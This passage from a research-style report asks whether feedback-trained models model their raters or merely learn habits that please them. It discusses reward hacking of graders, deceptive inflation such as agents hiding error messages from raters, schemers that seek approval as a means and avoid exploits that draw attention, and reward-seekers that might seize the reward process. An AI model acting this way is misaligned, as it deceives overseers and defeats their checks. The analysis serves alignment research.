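# Do AI systems trained on feedback model their raters, or learn habits that please them?

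## How can feedback training reward a rater's mistakes?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an AI system writes answers, people judge them, and training makes the approved kinds of answer more likely. Chatbot developers adopted the method because much of what they want from an answer, such as helpfulness or tact, is easier to recognize than to write down as a rule. They now also train models on the verdicts of automatic checkers. Both people and checkers can be wrong, and training reinforces a mistakenly approved answer just as it reinforces a good one.

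A system that scores well because of its raters' mistakes may have learned what those raters believe, what they check, and what impresses them. Or it may have learned only a few habits that happened to score well, such as using a confident tone or writing long answers. These two possibilities give different reasons to expect trouble when the raters change or are no longer there. Yet both can produce the same words because of how the training works.

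### The loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, and train it on sample questions and answers until it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Next they collect people's comparisons between pairs of outputs and train a second model to predict which output people will prefer. Finally, the first model answers new prompts, the second model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to raise the scores. To train InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this method, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

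The model under training is the policy, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The people who score or compare its outputs are raters, and the model that predicts their preferences is the reward model. It assigns a single number r to each prompt and output, and developers fit those numbers so that the probability of a rater preferring output 1 to output 2 comes out as

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

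Raters should choose two answers with equal scores equally often, and should prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The formula has no separate term for truth, so if raters regularly prefer a kind of answer for a bad reason, the reward model will score that kind of answer highly.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Random mistakes matter less because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. The harm comes from evaluator error, a systematic gap between what scores highly and what the developers want. This gap can also arise after the rating is done, even if the raters preferred the correct answer every time. According to Casper and colleagues,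 if the starting model's confident answers are also more often correct, the reward model will learn to score confidence itself highly, and training will then reinforce confidence in the policy.

### Graders in place of raters

Human comparisons cost money, so developers leave much of the scoring to graders, which are automated processes that do a rater's job. A reward model is one kind of grader. Another is a language model acting as a judge, which receives instructions, a prompt and one or more outputs, and returns a verdict. A well-known judge prompt that Lambert reprints includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, probably because its designers expected these to bias the verdict.

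For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly, by comparing a final answer or running tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that Lambert and his colleagues coined in 2024. It produced the current "reasoning" models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers also combine these checks with other methods. The last stage of training for DeepSeek's R1, the model that made verifiable rewards popular, used both verifiable rewards and reward models for general preferences. A single policy may therefore have learned from both raters' errors and graders' errors. This report uses "evaluator" for both where the difference does not matter.

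Training can reward an agent for exploiting a grader's errors. The checker for *Gaia2*, a benchmark for language-model agents, relies partly on a language-model judge. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that when its developers used the checker as a source of reward, the agent learned to stuff strings of increasingly complex code into its final action on search tasks. The strings overwhelmed the judge, which then passed outputs it should have failed. Adding a style check that wasn't specific to the task stopped this.

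How much a model exploits a grader's mistakes depends heavily on the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language-model judges on medical and scientific questions, measuring both against the majority vote of a reference panel of judges. The weaker judge agreed with the panel on 76–82% of responses, and the stronger on 92%. Training against the weaker judge raised that judge's score sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. With the stronger judge, the two scores stayed close together. Of the credit the stronger judge newly granted during training, 15–28% was still undeserved, but that share did not grow.

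Sometimes the true quality of the outputs falls while the score rises, which is what researchers usually mean by reward hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately flawed checkers, while an exact checker scored every output without affecting the training. In every replication, the policy trained against one overly generous checker earned less true reward than a policy trained on exact rewards, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Experiments like this are much easier with automated graders than with people, because researchers can run a better grader on every output and measure the gap between the scores.

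### What the update does

Training on raters' preferences and training on automatic checks use the same basic step, the policy-gradient update. In the simple form that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommend for language models, it treats the whole output as one action:

change in parameters ∝ (reward − baseline) × gradient of log π(output | prompt).

Here π(output | prompt) is the probability that the policy produces the output given the prompt, and the gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make that output more likely. The bracketed term determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The baseline is a running estimate of the usual reward. Subtracting it makes individual updates less erratic without changing the average update. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected reward for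 the prompt as the best baseline. The more elaborate algorithms in common use differ mainly in how they estimate whether an output was better than average and how they limit the size of each step.

An invented example shows what this does with a rater's mistake. Suppose a policy faces questions to which it never finds the right answer. Raters accept 60% of its wrong answers when it states them confidently and 30% when it hedges. Acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0. At first the policy writes both kinds equally often, so the expected reward, and with it the baseline, is

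0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.

Relative to the baseline, a confident answer gets an average reward of 0.60 − 0.45 = +0.15, and a hedged one gets 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15. Each individual update uses either +0.55 after an acceptance or −0.45 after a rejection, but over many updates the policy shifts toward confident answers. By the time 90% of answers are confident, the baseline has risen to 0.57, so a confident answer averages only +0.03 and a hedged one −0.27. Approval has risen from 45% to 57% and is heading toward 60%, even though none of the answers has been correct.

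If the policy had sometimes produced the correct answer, and raters had accepted correct answers 90% of the time, training would have favored correct answers over both styles. But the update can only strengthen outputs that the policy samples. Mistaken approval therefore does the most harm where good answers are rare or where evaluators cannot tell them from bad ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyzes imperfect automatic checkers and derives the conditions under which optimizing for a checker's reward raises that reward but lowers correctness.

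### The same text earns the same reward

In the invented example, two policies could answer a question with the same firm sentence, which gives the wrong date. One policy predicts that a hurried rater will probably mistake a firm tone for knowledge, and writes firmly for that reason. The other writes firmly about everything. The raters see only the sentence, not how the policy arrived at it, so they accept it with probability 0.6 in both cases, and both policies receive an average reward of 0.15 above the baseline.

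Most RLHF training also subtracts a penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to the model it started from. This penalty does not help to separate the two, because it compares the probabilities that the old and new models assign to a text. Two policies that started from the same model and assign the same probability to the sentence receive the same penalty for it.

The second factor in the update, the gradient, does depend on what happened inside. As Lambert explains it, the gradient works out which parameters contributed to an output, and the update then pushes them toward producing it more often or less often. In the first policy those include whatever parameters carried out the reckoning about the rater. In the second they are the ones that set the tone. Training strengthens whichever computation produced the rewarded text. (This is a little too tidy: one step changes many parameters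 at once, and if both computations had a hand in the sentence, both may grow stronger.)

The same account applies to written reasoning, because the policy samples the chain of thought as part of its response, and the reward usually comes only after the response is complete. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which used AI feedback in place of human raters, gave zero reward to every token (a word or piece of a word) before the last. The final score therefore affects the whole sequence, including reasoning that the evaluator may never have read. If the evaluator likes the answer, a chain of thought that dwells on the rater gets +0.15, and so does one that never mentions a rater. The score also doesn't depend on the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes its input, except through the text they lead to.

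### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater with no preference for confident answers can judge reasonably from the available evidence and still be wrong, because most of what the system did was out of sight. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. They meant to teach it to grasp an object, but it learned to move into their line of sight instead, which looked much the same as grasping on the screen.

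Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a theorem about human raters. In their model the policy acts in some environment, the rater sees only observations of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever course of events seems better in the light of that belief. Standard RLHF proceeds as though the rater had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore favors the policy with the highest value as the rater estimates it. Write J for a policy's true expected value and J_obs for the value that the rater's beliefs assign to it. Some courses of events look better to the rater than they are, and E⁺ is the average size of that overestimate under the policy. Others look worse than they are, and E⁻ is the average underestimate. By definition

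J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the truly optimal policy and the policy the rater would judge best each fall short by the other's standard, the second has a higher estimated value (J_obs) but a lower true value (J) than the first. The rater must therefore overestimate the second policy more (a higher E⁺), underestimate it less (a lower E⁻), or both. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when E⁺ and J_obs both rise, because the policy looks better than it is by a wider margin than the truly optimal policy does. They call it "overjustification" when E⁻ and J both fall, because the policy gives up real value to make a good impression. RLHF favors the second policy, which must show at least one of these. The proof assumes that the same events always yield the same observations, although different events may look alike.

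Lang and colleagues give two examples in which an agent installs software while the rater reads a log. In the first, the agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. A rater who sees nothing in the log has to guess whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. If the rater is not suspicious enough, the policy they rate highest is one that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, a successful installation normally produces no output, and a rater who is too suspicious of an empty log leads the agent to print long logs that nobody wants to read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next.

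A policy can be "deceptive" under this definition whatever it represents or intends, because the definition depends only on the rater's errors and the policy's value. In their experiments, Lang and colleagues fitted a reward model to the choices of a simulated rater, then found the best actions by value iteration, a standard procedure that calculates how much reward will follow from each possible action. When the simulated rater believed there was a 50% chance that a silent log concealed a failure, the resulting policy hid its errors. The rater's beliefs shaped the reward scores, which determined the policy's actions, so the policy didn't need to represent the rater. A capable language model might learn the same behavior by considering what a user will conclude from an empty log. The theorem holds for either mechanism, but it describes behavior at the optimum, which real training may never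 reach.

A policy could produce the confident wrong answer and the silent log in two ways. It may have some model of what its evaluator believes or rewards, and choose its output to suit. Or it may simply repeat the kinds of output that were rewarded before, without any model of an evaluator.

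## What separates modeling the rater from a habit that pleases raters?

A policy can have a model of its raters without using it, and it may use one for more than one reason. We can therefore ask three questions about a policy that has learned to please its raters: whether it contains any information about what they believe or reward, whether that information affects what it writes, and, if so, whether the policy seeks approval for its own sake or as a step toward something else.

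Evaluator modeling requires that the answer to the first two questions be yes, so the policy must represent what its evaluator believes or rewards, and that representation must guide its output. Rater modeling is the narrower case in which the evaluator is a person. A rater-pleasing habit is a behavior that training reinforced because evaluators scored it highly, and that the policy now produces without using any model of them. The third question applies only to evaluator modeling, because a habit has no aim that approval could serve.

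### A test with two variables

Let x be the input, and let b be the policy's belief about what earns reward. "Belief" here means only information in the network that could affect the output. The policy gives each possible output y a probability π(y | x, b). For a habit,

π(y | x, b) = π(y | x, b′) for every pair of beliefs b and b′.

If a policy models its evaluator, the two sides of the equation differ on at least some inputs, and its behavior shifts toward whatever it now believes is rewarded. The direction matters because a policy that merely made more mistakes whenever its beliefs about grading changed would also make the two sides differ, without trying to please anyone.

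The invented example has two firm-sounding policies. One writes firmly 90% of the time whatever it believes about raters. The other writes firmly 90% of the time when it believes raters favor firmness and 10% of the time when it believes they favor hedging. Raters do favor firmness during training, and the second policy has learned this, so both are firm in 90% of their answers. More samples from training would not distinguish them.

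A policy can also be a mixture. Suppose that 70% of its answers come from the habit, and 30% from a process that writes firmly 95% of the time when it expects firmness to pay and 5% of the time when it expects hedging to pay. The share of firm answers under the two beliefs is then

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.915 and 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645.

The mixture has a gap of 27 percentage points, compared with zero for the pure habit and 80 for the policy that switches between 90% and 10%. In training, the mixture would look almost exactly like either of the other two.

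Changing the belief b while holding the input x fixed is hard because a policy gets many of its beliefs from its input. If a user writes "my boss reads these and hates hedging", the sentence changes both b and x, and a habit might respond to the words alone. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid this problem by finetuning two copies of a model on invented documents, with claims about its grader for one copy and the opposite claims for the other, then giving both copies the same tasks.

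They also found a flaw in the simple version of the test. A policy that aims only to serve its users may start writing differently after learning that the grader likes some feature, because it infers that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. The equation would count such a policy as modeling its grader for the grader's sake, when it was using the grader's preferences as evidence about what users want. The fix is to add a variable, u, for what the policy believes users want, and to test cases where b and u conflict. In those cases, a shift toward the grader's preference can't be explained as an attempt to serve users.

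What b must contain depends on the evaluator. Software tests have only conditions for passing, while a person has tastes and beliefs about the facts, which may be false. To model the rater who reads the installation log in Lang and colleagues' example, a policy needs a belief about what the rater believes. So success at modeling automated graders, which Højmark and colleagues measured, doesn't by itself establish that a policy can model people, or that it does.

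### Fixed, adaptive, and adaptive to what?

One version of the distinction, from online discussion of the 2026 models, separates reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. Only the pursuit of reward adapts to new evidence in the conversation. Suppose an agent has learned to suppress error messages from a broken installation because its rater reads only the log, and then learns that the rater will be watching the screen. If suppressing errors is a reflex, the agent keeps doing it. If the agent is pursuing the rater's approval, it looks for another way to hide the failure, or perhaps repairs the installation.

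Anyone can apply this criterion without looking inside the network. A rougher test is whether the policy has to reason before it acts, since a behavior that is always the same requires no reasoning. But a network can do some reasoning internally without writing it down, so a lack of written reasoning is weak evidence that the policy didn't reason.

The fixed-or-adaptive criterion needs one amendment, because a policy can be adaptive without modeling its evaluator. A policy might have learned to make tasks look finished, and might find a new way to do so whenever a file is missing or a test fails, without representing an evaluator at all. Such a policy would adapt to obstacles but ignore reliable information that the grader had stopped caring about appearances. The criterion should therefore be whether the policy adapts to evidence about its evaluator.

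Work on how training selects among motivations offers another account that covers policies like this. It treats a motivation as a part of the policy that favors whichever actions it predicts will lead to a certain outcome. That outcome might be reward, something that usually comes before reward, such as passing tests or a pleased user, or something that reward makes possible, such as later influence. One policy can contain many motivations, and it may be just a patchwork of those that happened to score well. By the definition used here, a policy that flexibly pursues the appearance of success without ever consulting a model of its evaluator still has a rater-pleasing habit, though the word "habit" understates its flexibility. Psychologists call the human equivalent a goal habit, in which a cue triggers the goal automatically and the person then pursues it with ingenuity. Someone addicted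 to a drug, for example, may think up entirely new ways to get it.

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns that grader's approval. The grader can be a reward model in training, an automated scorer in testing or a monitor in deployment. They measure reward-seeking as the causal sensitivity of behavior to beliefs about the grader, which is the gap computed above with b and u set against each other. A model does not qualify if it takes highly rewarded actions without representing reward, or if it has only learned a single trick for cheating, such as always adding an instruction to skip the difficult tests. They tie the measurement to a particular set of inputs because the same model may rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders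 on programming tasks that resemble its training.

This last point seems right, and it makes some disputes easier to settle, because two people who use the same model for different work can truthfully report opposite things about it.

### Hard cases

Suppose a user has complained twice about a chatbot praising her. When asked whether she enjoys praise, the chatbot correctly says she doesn't, but then praises her next question. It has a model of the user and isn't using it, which looks like a clear case of habit. Regular users of current chatbots report similar failures.

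But the user may not be the evaluator the policy learned to please. The reward may have come from a language-model judge that was told to score only whether the reply was encouraging. A policy that consulted an accurate model of that judge would keep praising her too, because her complaints would not affect the score. If the judge had instead read the whole conversation and decided whether she was satisfied, a policy with a decent model of it would have stopped. The continued praise therefore shows that the policy is not modeling her approval, but it shows little about whether the policy is modeling another evaluator unless we know what that evaluator scored.

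A policy can appear to model its rater when it is only following rules keyed to cues about the reader. Suppose it writes warmly to students and tersely to engineers. Its outputs are in a sense tailored, but a short list of if-then rules would produce them without representing anyone's preferences. Distinguishing the two would require a case where the cue doesn't match the preference, such as an engineer whose reviewer is known to like warmth.

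*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes close to this test, but uses automated scoring instead of a human reader. In its experiments, checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, received a hint about what the environment rewarded, with a label that varied. The model did not exploit the hint when the label was negative, such as "cost" or "loss", but exploited it increasingly over training when the label was a term like "score" or "grade". Rewording the instructions changed the rates considerably, but a late checkpoint always exploited the hint more often than an early one or the released model did.

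These results count against a rule triggered by one particular word or by any conspicuous hint, but they fit a broader rule of raising any quantity with a favorable name. A model that has read a great deal of English could learn that rule without modeling a grader. Oddly, the labels that the model left alone include "evaluation", even though an evaluation isn't a bad thing to do well on. Perhaps the word suggested a test of the model's conduct, in which case the model was responding to more than whether the label sounded good.

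Reasoning about raters can also harden into a habit. Early in training a policy might work out each time that hurried people take firmness for knowledge. A policy that simply starts its sentence firmly gets the same reward and skips the reckoning. If training ends up favoring the shortcut, a changed belief about raters no longer changes the sentence, and the behavior has become a habit by the definition, whatever its history. (A trace of the old reasoning might survive in the network. It would be a representation without an effect.)

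Talk about graders can become a habit. If remarks such as "the grader will want this" have often preceded rewarded shortcuts, training may have reinforced the remark along with the shortcut. A model that writes the remark might then be repeating a phrase or making an excuse. Models have occasionally described the grading correctly and then, a little later, claimed that the grader rewards breaking an explicit constraint. This is hard to explain if such remarks always report a belief that guides the answer.

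A policy can model its grader and still get it wrong. It may predict a reward for long answers when the grader is indifferent to length, or treat an ordinary conversation as a graded test. According to Højmark and colleagues, analyses of written reasoning suggest that current frontier models do make such mistakes. They set the matter aside on the grounds that any model can learn its target wrongly and that further training usually reduces the error. From the outside, though, such a mistake looks much like a habit, because the policy keeps doing something that earns no reward. Convincing evidence of what the grader really rewards can distinguish the two, since only a policy that is modeling the grader will change its behavior in response.

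### Is it all one continuum?

Several people have objected that the split between reflexes and pursuit is artificial. They argue that as training becomes more varied, a reflex will come to depend on more features of the situation, including reasoning that the policy has already written. With enough variation, the reflex will look like pursuit, without the network ever changing in kind. They compare this to animal brains, which also consist of simple reflexes layered on one another. They add that, described abstractly enough, a fixed habit and an elaborate plan to satisfy a grader are both learned ways of turning an input into an output that scores well.

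This is hard to dispute as a point about what networks are made of, but whether it matters depends on how policies at different places on the continuum would behave. Suppose that evaluators can differ on ten yes-or-no points of taste, such as length, tone and hedging, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible evaluators. A single fixed style suits one of them perfectly and some others tolerably. A policy that memorized a complete style for each evaluator would need 1,024 entries. Ten rules, each keyed to one point ("if this reader wants brevity, be brief"), would cover all 1,024, including combinations that never came up in training. Now suppose a new evaluator cares about an eleventh point, on which no evaluator in training had any preference. None of the ten rules covers it, but a policy that tries to infer what the current evaluator rewards can still respond correctly if it can find out what that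 preference is.

The objectors are right that there are intermediate policies, and probably right that no natural boundary runs between them. The policies still behave differently when the eleventh preference arrives. But the objection does show that anyone asking whether a policy models its evaluator must specify how much, on which inputs, and across what range of changes in the evaluator. Højmark and colleagues already allow for this by defining reward-seeking as a matter of degree on a specified range of inputs.

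The objection is more serious for the variable b. The equation treats a policy's belief about what earns reward as a single quantity, but a network may hold many separate pieces of information about grading, some of which affect its code and others its tone. It also may not distinguish graders, users and developers the way researchers do. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that if the concepts in their documents badly mismatch the model's own, a change in behavior could be noise. A small gap could then reflect either a habit or a belief that the experimenters had failed to influence.

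### Approval as an end or as a means

Two policies can be equally sensitive to what the grader rewards but seek approval for different reasons. One seeks approval as an end in itself, which Højmark and colleagues call terminal reward-seeking. The other seeks it to protect a further objective, which they call instrumental reward-seeking. Such a policy might seek approval to avoid modification, keep its options open or gain influence later. Their definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both kinds because, under oversight, both produce behavior that follows beliefs about what earns reward.

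Policies that seek approval as an end can also differ in whether they aim for a high score only in the current episode (one run of a task, from the prompt to the score) or in later episodes too. A policy that aims only for the current score has no reason to protect its chances of future use, so a test that offers it an easy illicit gain may well expose it. A policy that also aims for later scores may pass up the gain to avoid exposure, and in practice it then begins to behave like a policy that seeks approval only as a means to another end.

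A policy may have a benign further reason for seeking raters' approval. It might do so because raters usually know what helps users, in which case it would side with users if it learned that raters approved of something useless. A test could reveal this by leading the policy to believe that the evaluator favors one response but another would help users more. Such a policy would show little or no sensitivity to the evaluator. The rest of this comparison concerns policies that follow the evaluator even against users' interests.

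### What each predicts

The table assumes no further training after the change, except where it mentions training. It also assumes that a policy that models its evaluator finds out about the change. In the last two columns, a change in the evaluator affects behavior only through b, so those policies would behave as before if the change were secret, at least until the results revealed it.

| Change | Rater-pleasing habit | Approval as an end | Approval as a means |
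|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator with opposite tastes | Continues, and scores fall | Adopts the new tastes | Adopts them if this evaluator's approval still serves the further end |
| An error that training never rewarded | Leaves it alone, unless an old habit happens to fit | Exploits it if able to find it | Exploits it if the gain is worth the risk of discovery |
| No evaluator | Continues | Unsettled | Turns to the further end |
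| A corrected evaluator | Continues until training weakens it | Drops the corrected error and looks for others | Does the same while the evaluator has power over it |
| A more capable model | Same habit, perhaps more polished | Predicts the evaluator better and finds more errors | Also judges better when approval matters |

The invented policies illustrate the top row with numbers. Suppose the raters' tastes reverse, and they now accept 30% of firm wrong answers and 60% of hedged ones. Before the change, both policies were firm 90% of the time and won approval for 57% of their answers. The habit policy is still firm 90% of the time, so its approval falls to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 33%. The policy that models raters is now firm only 10% of the time, which returns its approval to 57%, though neither policy has become more truthful.

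A grader error that training never rewarded gives a more one-sided test, because the result is informative mainly if the policy exploits the error. Habits learned in training are a poor explanation for finding and exploiting an unfamiliar error. If the policy does nothing, it may not model the grader, may not have noticed the error, or may have noticed it and judged exploiting it too risky. That last possibility arises mainly when the policy seeks approval as a means to an end, because a policy that cares about its later influence has more to lose from being caught.

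The reason a policy seeks approval matters most when the evaluator disappears. A habit continues, whether good or bad, so how it looked in training is a fair guide to what it will do. A policy that seeks approval as a means to something else has no reason to satisfy graders who have stopped supervising it or can't affect anything it cares about. If a policy seeks approval as an end, that definition alone doesn't predict what it will do. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a policy no longer has a fixed target, because the approval it was tracking is no longer defined. But Meinke, one of the paper's co-authors, allows that a reward-seeker might behave well in unfamiliar settings if it starts predicting what a good reward model would reward there. It might equally keep predicting what the flawed grader from its training would reward.

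After an evaluator is corrected, a policy that models it may drop a fault as soon as it learns that the fault no longer earns reward, while a habit may persist through many rounds of training. The faster improvement looks better but may be worse. Højmark and colleagues worry that training a reward-seeker against some misbehavior might only update its beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. If it correctly anticipates the grader throughout training, it scores highly and training has nothing to penalize.

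The prediction about more capable models is the shakiest, because it assumes the policy's disposition stays fixed while its abilities grow. Developers usually add capability through more training, which can also change the disposition. Still, a policy that predicts evaluators better has more ways to win approval it doesn't deserve, and Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the limit a reward-seeker may try to seize control of the reward process. Greater ability alone wouldn't turn a habit of writing firmly into that kind of behavior.

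### What an observer could see

Habits ought to be easy to spot because they recur across unrelated contexts and can be counted. A policy might open with the same compliment to a novelist and an accountant, or claim success whether its code works or is broken. Evaluator modeling leaves less of a pattern because the output changes with the evaluator. A single answer may look entirely suitable, and you can find the flaw only by comparing it with what the policy writes when it expects a different evaluator. A policy that seeks approval as a means to another goal also has a reason to avoid exploits that would attract attention, so a clean record is weaker evidence of good conduct.

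Written reasoning should provide more evidence about evaluator modeling than about habits, particularly when an exploit takes several steps and a failed attempt forces the policy to think again. OpenAI found that in o3 and newer models, some stretches of training aimed at capabilities increased reasoning about how a scenario was rewarded, graded or overseen. Its researchers use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. Such reasoning shows that the policy represents feedback or oversight, but not that this representation caused the answer. Højmark and colleagues report that reasoning about graders often doesn't correspond clearly to the final action. The absence of such reasoning doesn't prove a habit either, since a policy can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

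Researchers can look for information about an evaluator inside the network with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the model's activations. Finding it barely helps distinguish evaluator modeling from a habit, because a capable language model will probably represent its reader whether or not it uses that representation to choose a tone. Steering, which means adding or removing a direction in the activations to see how behavior changes, should distinguish them. If researchers could steer only the policy's belief about what its evaluator rewards, the output should change only if the policy models its evaluator. But a direction may also carry other things, such as a general tendency to try hard or to write formally. Removing it could then suppress a habit too, and researchers could mistake the result for evidence of evaluator modeling.

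## When does training favor one over the other?

When a habit and a model of the evaluator produce the same words, the policy-gradient update does not favor either one. Any bias toward one must come from the variety of tasks and evaluators in training, or from what the policy could already do when training began. In 2022, when there was little evidence either way, alignment researchers drew nearly opposite conclusions from these factors.

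### Two arguments from 2022

The case for evaluator modeling began with a thought experiment in which a company uses human feedback to train one powerful model on many kinds of task, such as programming, forecasting and writing novels. A model trained on only one kind of task can score well by memorizing patterns, but this model can't memorize enough to do very well on all of them, so it has to learn principles that hold across tasks, including how people think. Every judgment also gives it some information about what raters notice and care about, and if it learns to do AI research, it will have to understand how raters and rewards work. By the end of training, it would know its raters at least as well as a literature student knows how a professor's politics affect grades.

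The argument continues that a model can use this knowledge to get more reward, because raters make systematic mistakes and on some questions score what they already believe above the truth. A policy that is always honest therefore gets less reward than one that lies only when it correctly predicts that a lie will score better. Better raters, or tests designed to catch lies, remove some of these opportunities, but the selectively lying policy still scores higher unless they remove all of them, in which case the two policies tie.

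This comparison is between evaluator modeling and honesty, but habits that please raters can also earn more reward than honesty. A policy that has learned to flatter, sound confident and agree with raters' politics will earn much of the reward that an honest policy misses, without predicting anyone's reaction. The argument that modeling also beats habits therefore depends on the earlier claim that tasks will be too varied for habits to cover.

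The opposing argument was that a policy doesn't naturally come to pursue reward, because reward strengthens the computations that preceded it, and those are usually about the task. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The press reinforces what the robot's network was just doing, which was recognizing trash and moving an arm. The robot may later learn what the button does. But if it has never acted in order to get the button pressed, training has never strengthened that motive, and the new knowledge gives it no reason to seize the button. Likewise, nobody expects the robot to pursue blue walls just because the walls were blue every time it earned a reward.

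Selection for high reward also doesn't show that the resulting policy will aim at reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it produced people who mostly care about other things. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for earning reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the highest-reward policy, but only with far more exploration than any real training run involves.

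These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Under the second argument, reward won't become a policy's main goal, but a policy can model its raters without having that goal. It might use such a model because satisfying raters is part of finishing the task. The second argument also depends on thoughts about reward being rare early in training, since training can't strengthen thoughts that never occur. That was a fair assumption for a network that starts with no knowledge, but a language model has already been trained on text about exams, bosses and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward, so it may reason about its raters from the beginning. The researcher who made this argument conceded the point in 2025 and now considers the question empirical.

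### Different motives, same score

The account of motivations given earlier, known as the behavioral selection model, explains why high reward leaves the question open. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* summarizes it, the actions that a motivation favors have a chain of effects:

action → reward → influence on the deployed model → whatever that influence makes possible.

A motivation is "fit" if the actions it favors give it influence over how the deployed model behaves. Redwood Research identifies three main families of motivation that could be as fit as possible. Fitness-seekers aim at this influence or at something that leads directly to it, and reward-seekers are the best-known example. Schemers seek influence as a means to a further goal. "Kludges" are patchworks of motivations that aim at earlier causes of influence. For example, a patchwork might include one motivation to make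 tests pass and another to make essays look thorough, and together its motivations would favor the rewarded action in every training context.

For example, suppose training consists of programming tasks with automatic tests, essays for a judge that scores longer ones higher, and medical questions for raters who like caution. A reward-seeker works out what each evaluator rewards and produces it. A patchwork has a drive to pass tests, a habit of writing long essays and a habit of recommending a doctor. If both always produce the preferred output, both get the maximum reward, and further training on these tasks favors neither.

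According to Redwood Research, which one training favors depends on other properties, which it calls implicit priors. A reward-seeker's single goal applies everywhere, so training can always reinforce it, whereas each part of the patchwork is reinforced only where it is active. Schemers also have a single goal, but they must also reason that they should seek reward only as long as it serves that goal. This extra reasoning never changes what they do in training, so it may disappear and leave an ordinary fitness-seeker.

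This explains how several outcomes are possible but doesn't predict which one will occur. It also applies to policies that score about as well as they can, and Redwood Research admits that nobody knows how close real training comes to that point. Before training reaches it, the two mechanisms may earn different rewards.

### When identifying the evaluator pays

In an invented example, a share p of evaluators reward long answers and the rest reward short ones. An answer earns 1 if its length suits the evaluator and 0 if it doesn't. A policy that always writes long answers averages p, and one that always writes short answers averages 1 − p. The best fixed habit therefore scores the larger of the two, max(p, 1 − p). Choosing the length at random can't do better, because its average lies between them.

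Another policy identifies the evaluator's type correctly with probability q and writes to suit. It scores q, so it beats the best habit only if

q > max(p, 1 − p).

If q is 0.8, modeling scores 0.8. The habit of writing long answers scores 0.6 if 60% of evaluators like them, which gives modeling a large advantage. If 95% like them, the habit scores 0.95, so training favors the habit.

A more careful modeler would consider how common each type of evaluator is. With p = 0.95, the policy correctly identifies a lover of short answers in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of cases, and mistakes a lover of long answers for one in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. So even when an evaluator seems to want a short answer, a long one is more likely to please them. The careful modeler therefore writes long answers every time, and its outputs and score of 0.95 are the same as the habit's.

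Habits can depend on clues too. If evaluators who like short answers tend to write short questions, a policy could learn to match the length of its answer to the length of the question. That rule uses the same clue as the modeler and also scores q, so the inequality only shows when training favors adapting to the evaluator, whether through a model or a habit. With one point of taste and one clue, a rule with two branches is enough. Modeling gains an advantage over such rules when evaluators care about something that none of the rules covers, like the eleventh point of taste in the earlier example.

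### Costs and lucky accidents

Working out what an evaluator wants takes computation, and some training penalizes long reasoning. If the penalty averages c, training favors modeling only if q − c > max(p, 1 − p). In the 60% case, this holds for any penalty below 0.2, but in the 95% case it fails even with no penalty. A policy can avoid much of the penalty by storing its conclusions instead of deriving them each time, which is one way that reasoning about raters can become a habit.

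Training can't reinforce an exploit until the policy has tried it, so exploration also matters. Suppose an unusual exploit turns up by accident in one out of 10,000 outputs. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 outputs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. A policy that models its grader might arrive at the exploit by reasoning in one output out of 100, and would then almost certainly try it at least once in 1,000 outputs. Training could then strengthen the exploit, the reasoning that led to it, or both. Modeling the grader may therefore matter most for finding an exploit, even if the policy later repeats it out of habit.

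This advantage is smaller for exploits that a policy can reach gradually. An answer can become slightly longer or more flattering, and each small change can earn a little more reward than the one before, so training can produce flattery without anyone having thought of it. An exploit that earns no reward until several steps have all succeeded is much harder to reach this way.

### A toy model with many tasks

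A toy model that an alignment researcher posted online in 2026 deals with transfer, the extent to which learning on one task carries over to others. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt the policy reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning, and in any other attempt it relies on skills local to the task. Let ρ be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, S the average reward of such attempts and L the average reward of the others. Then

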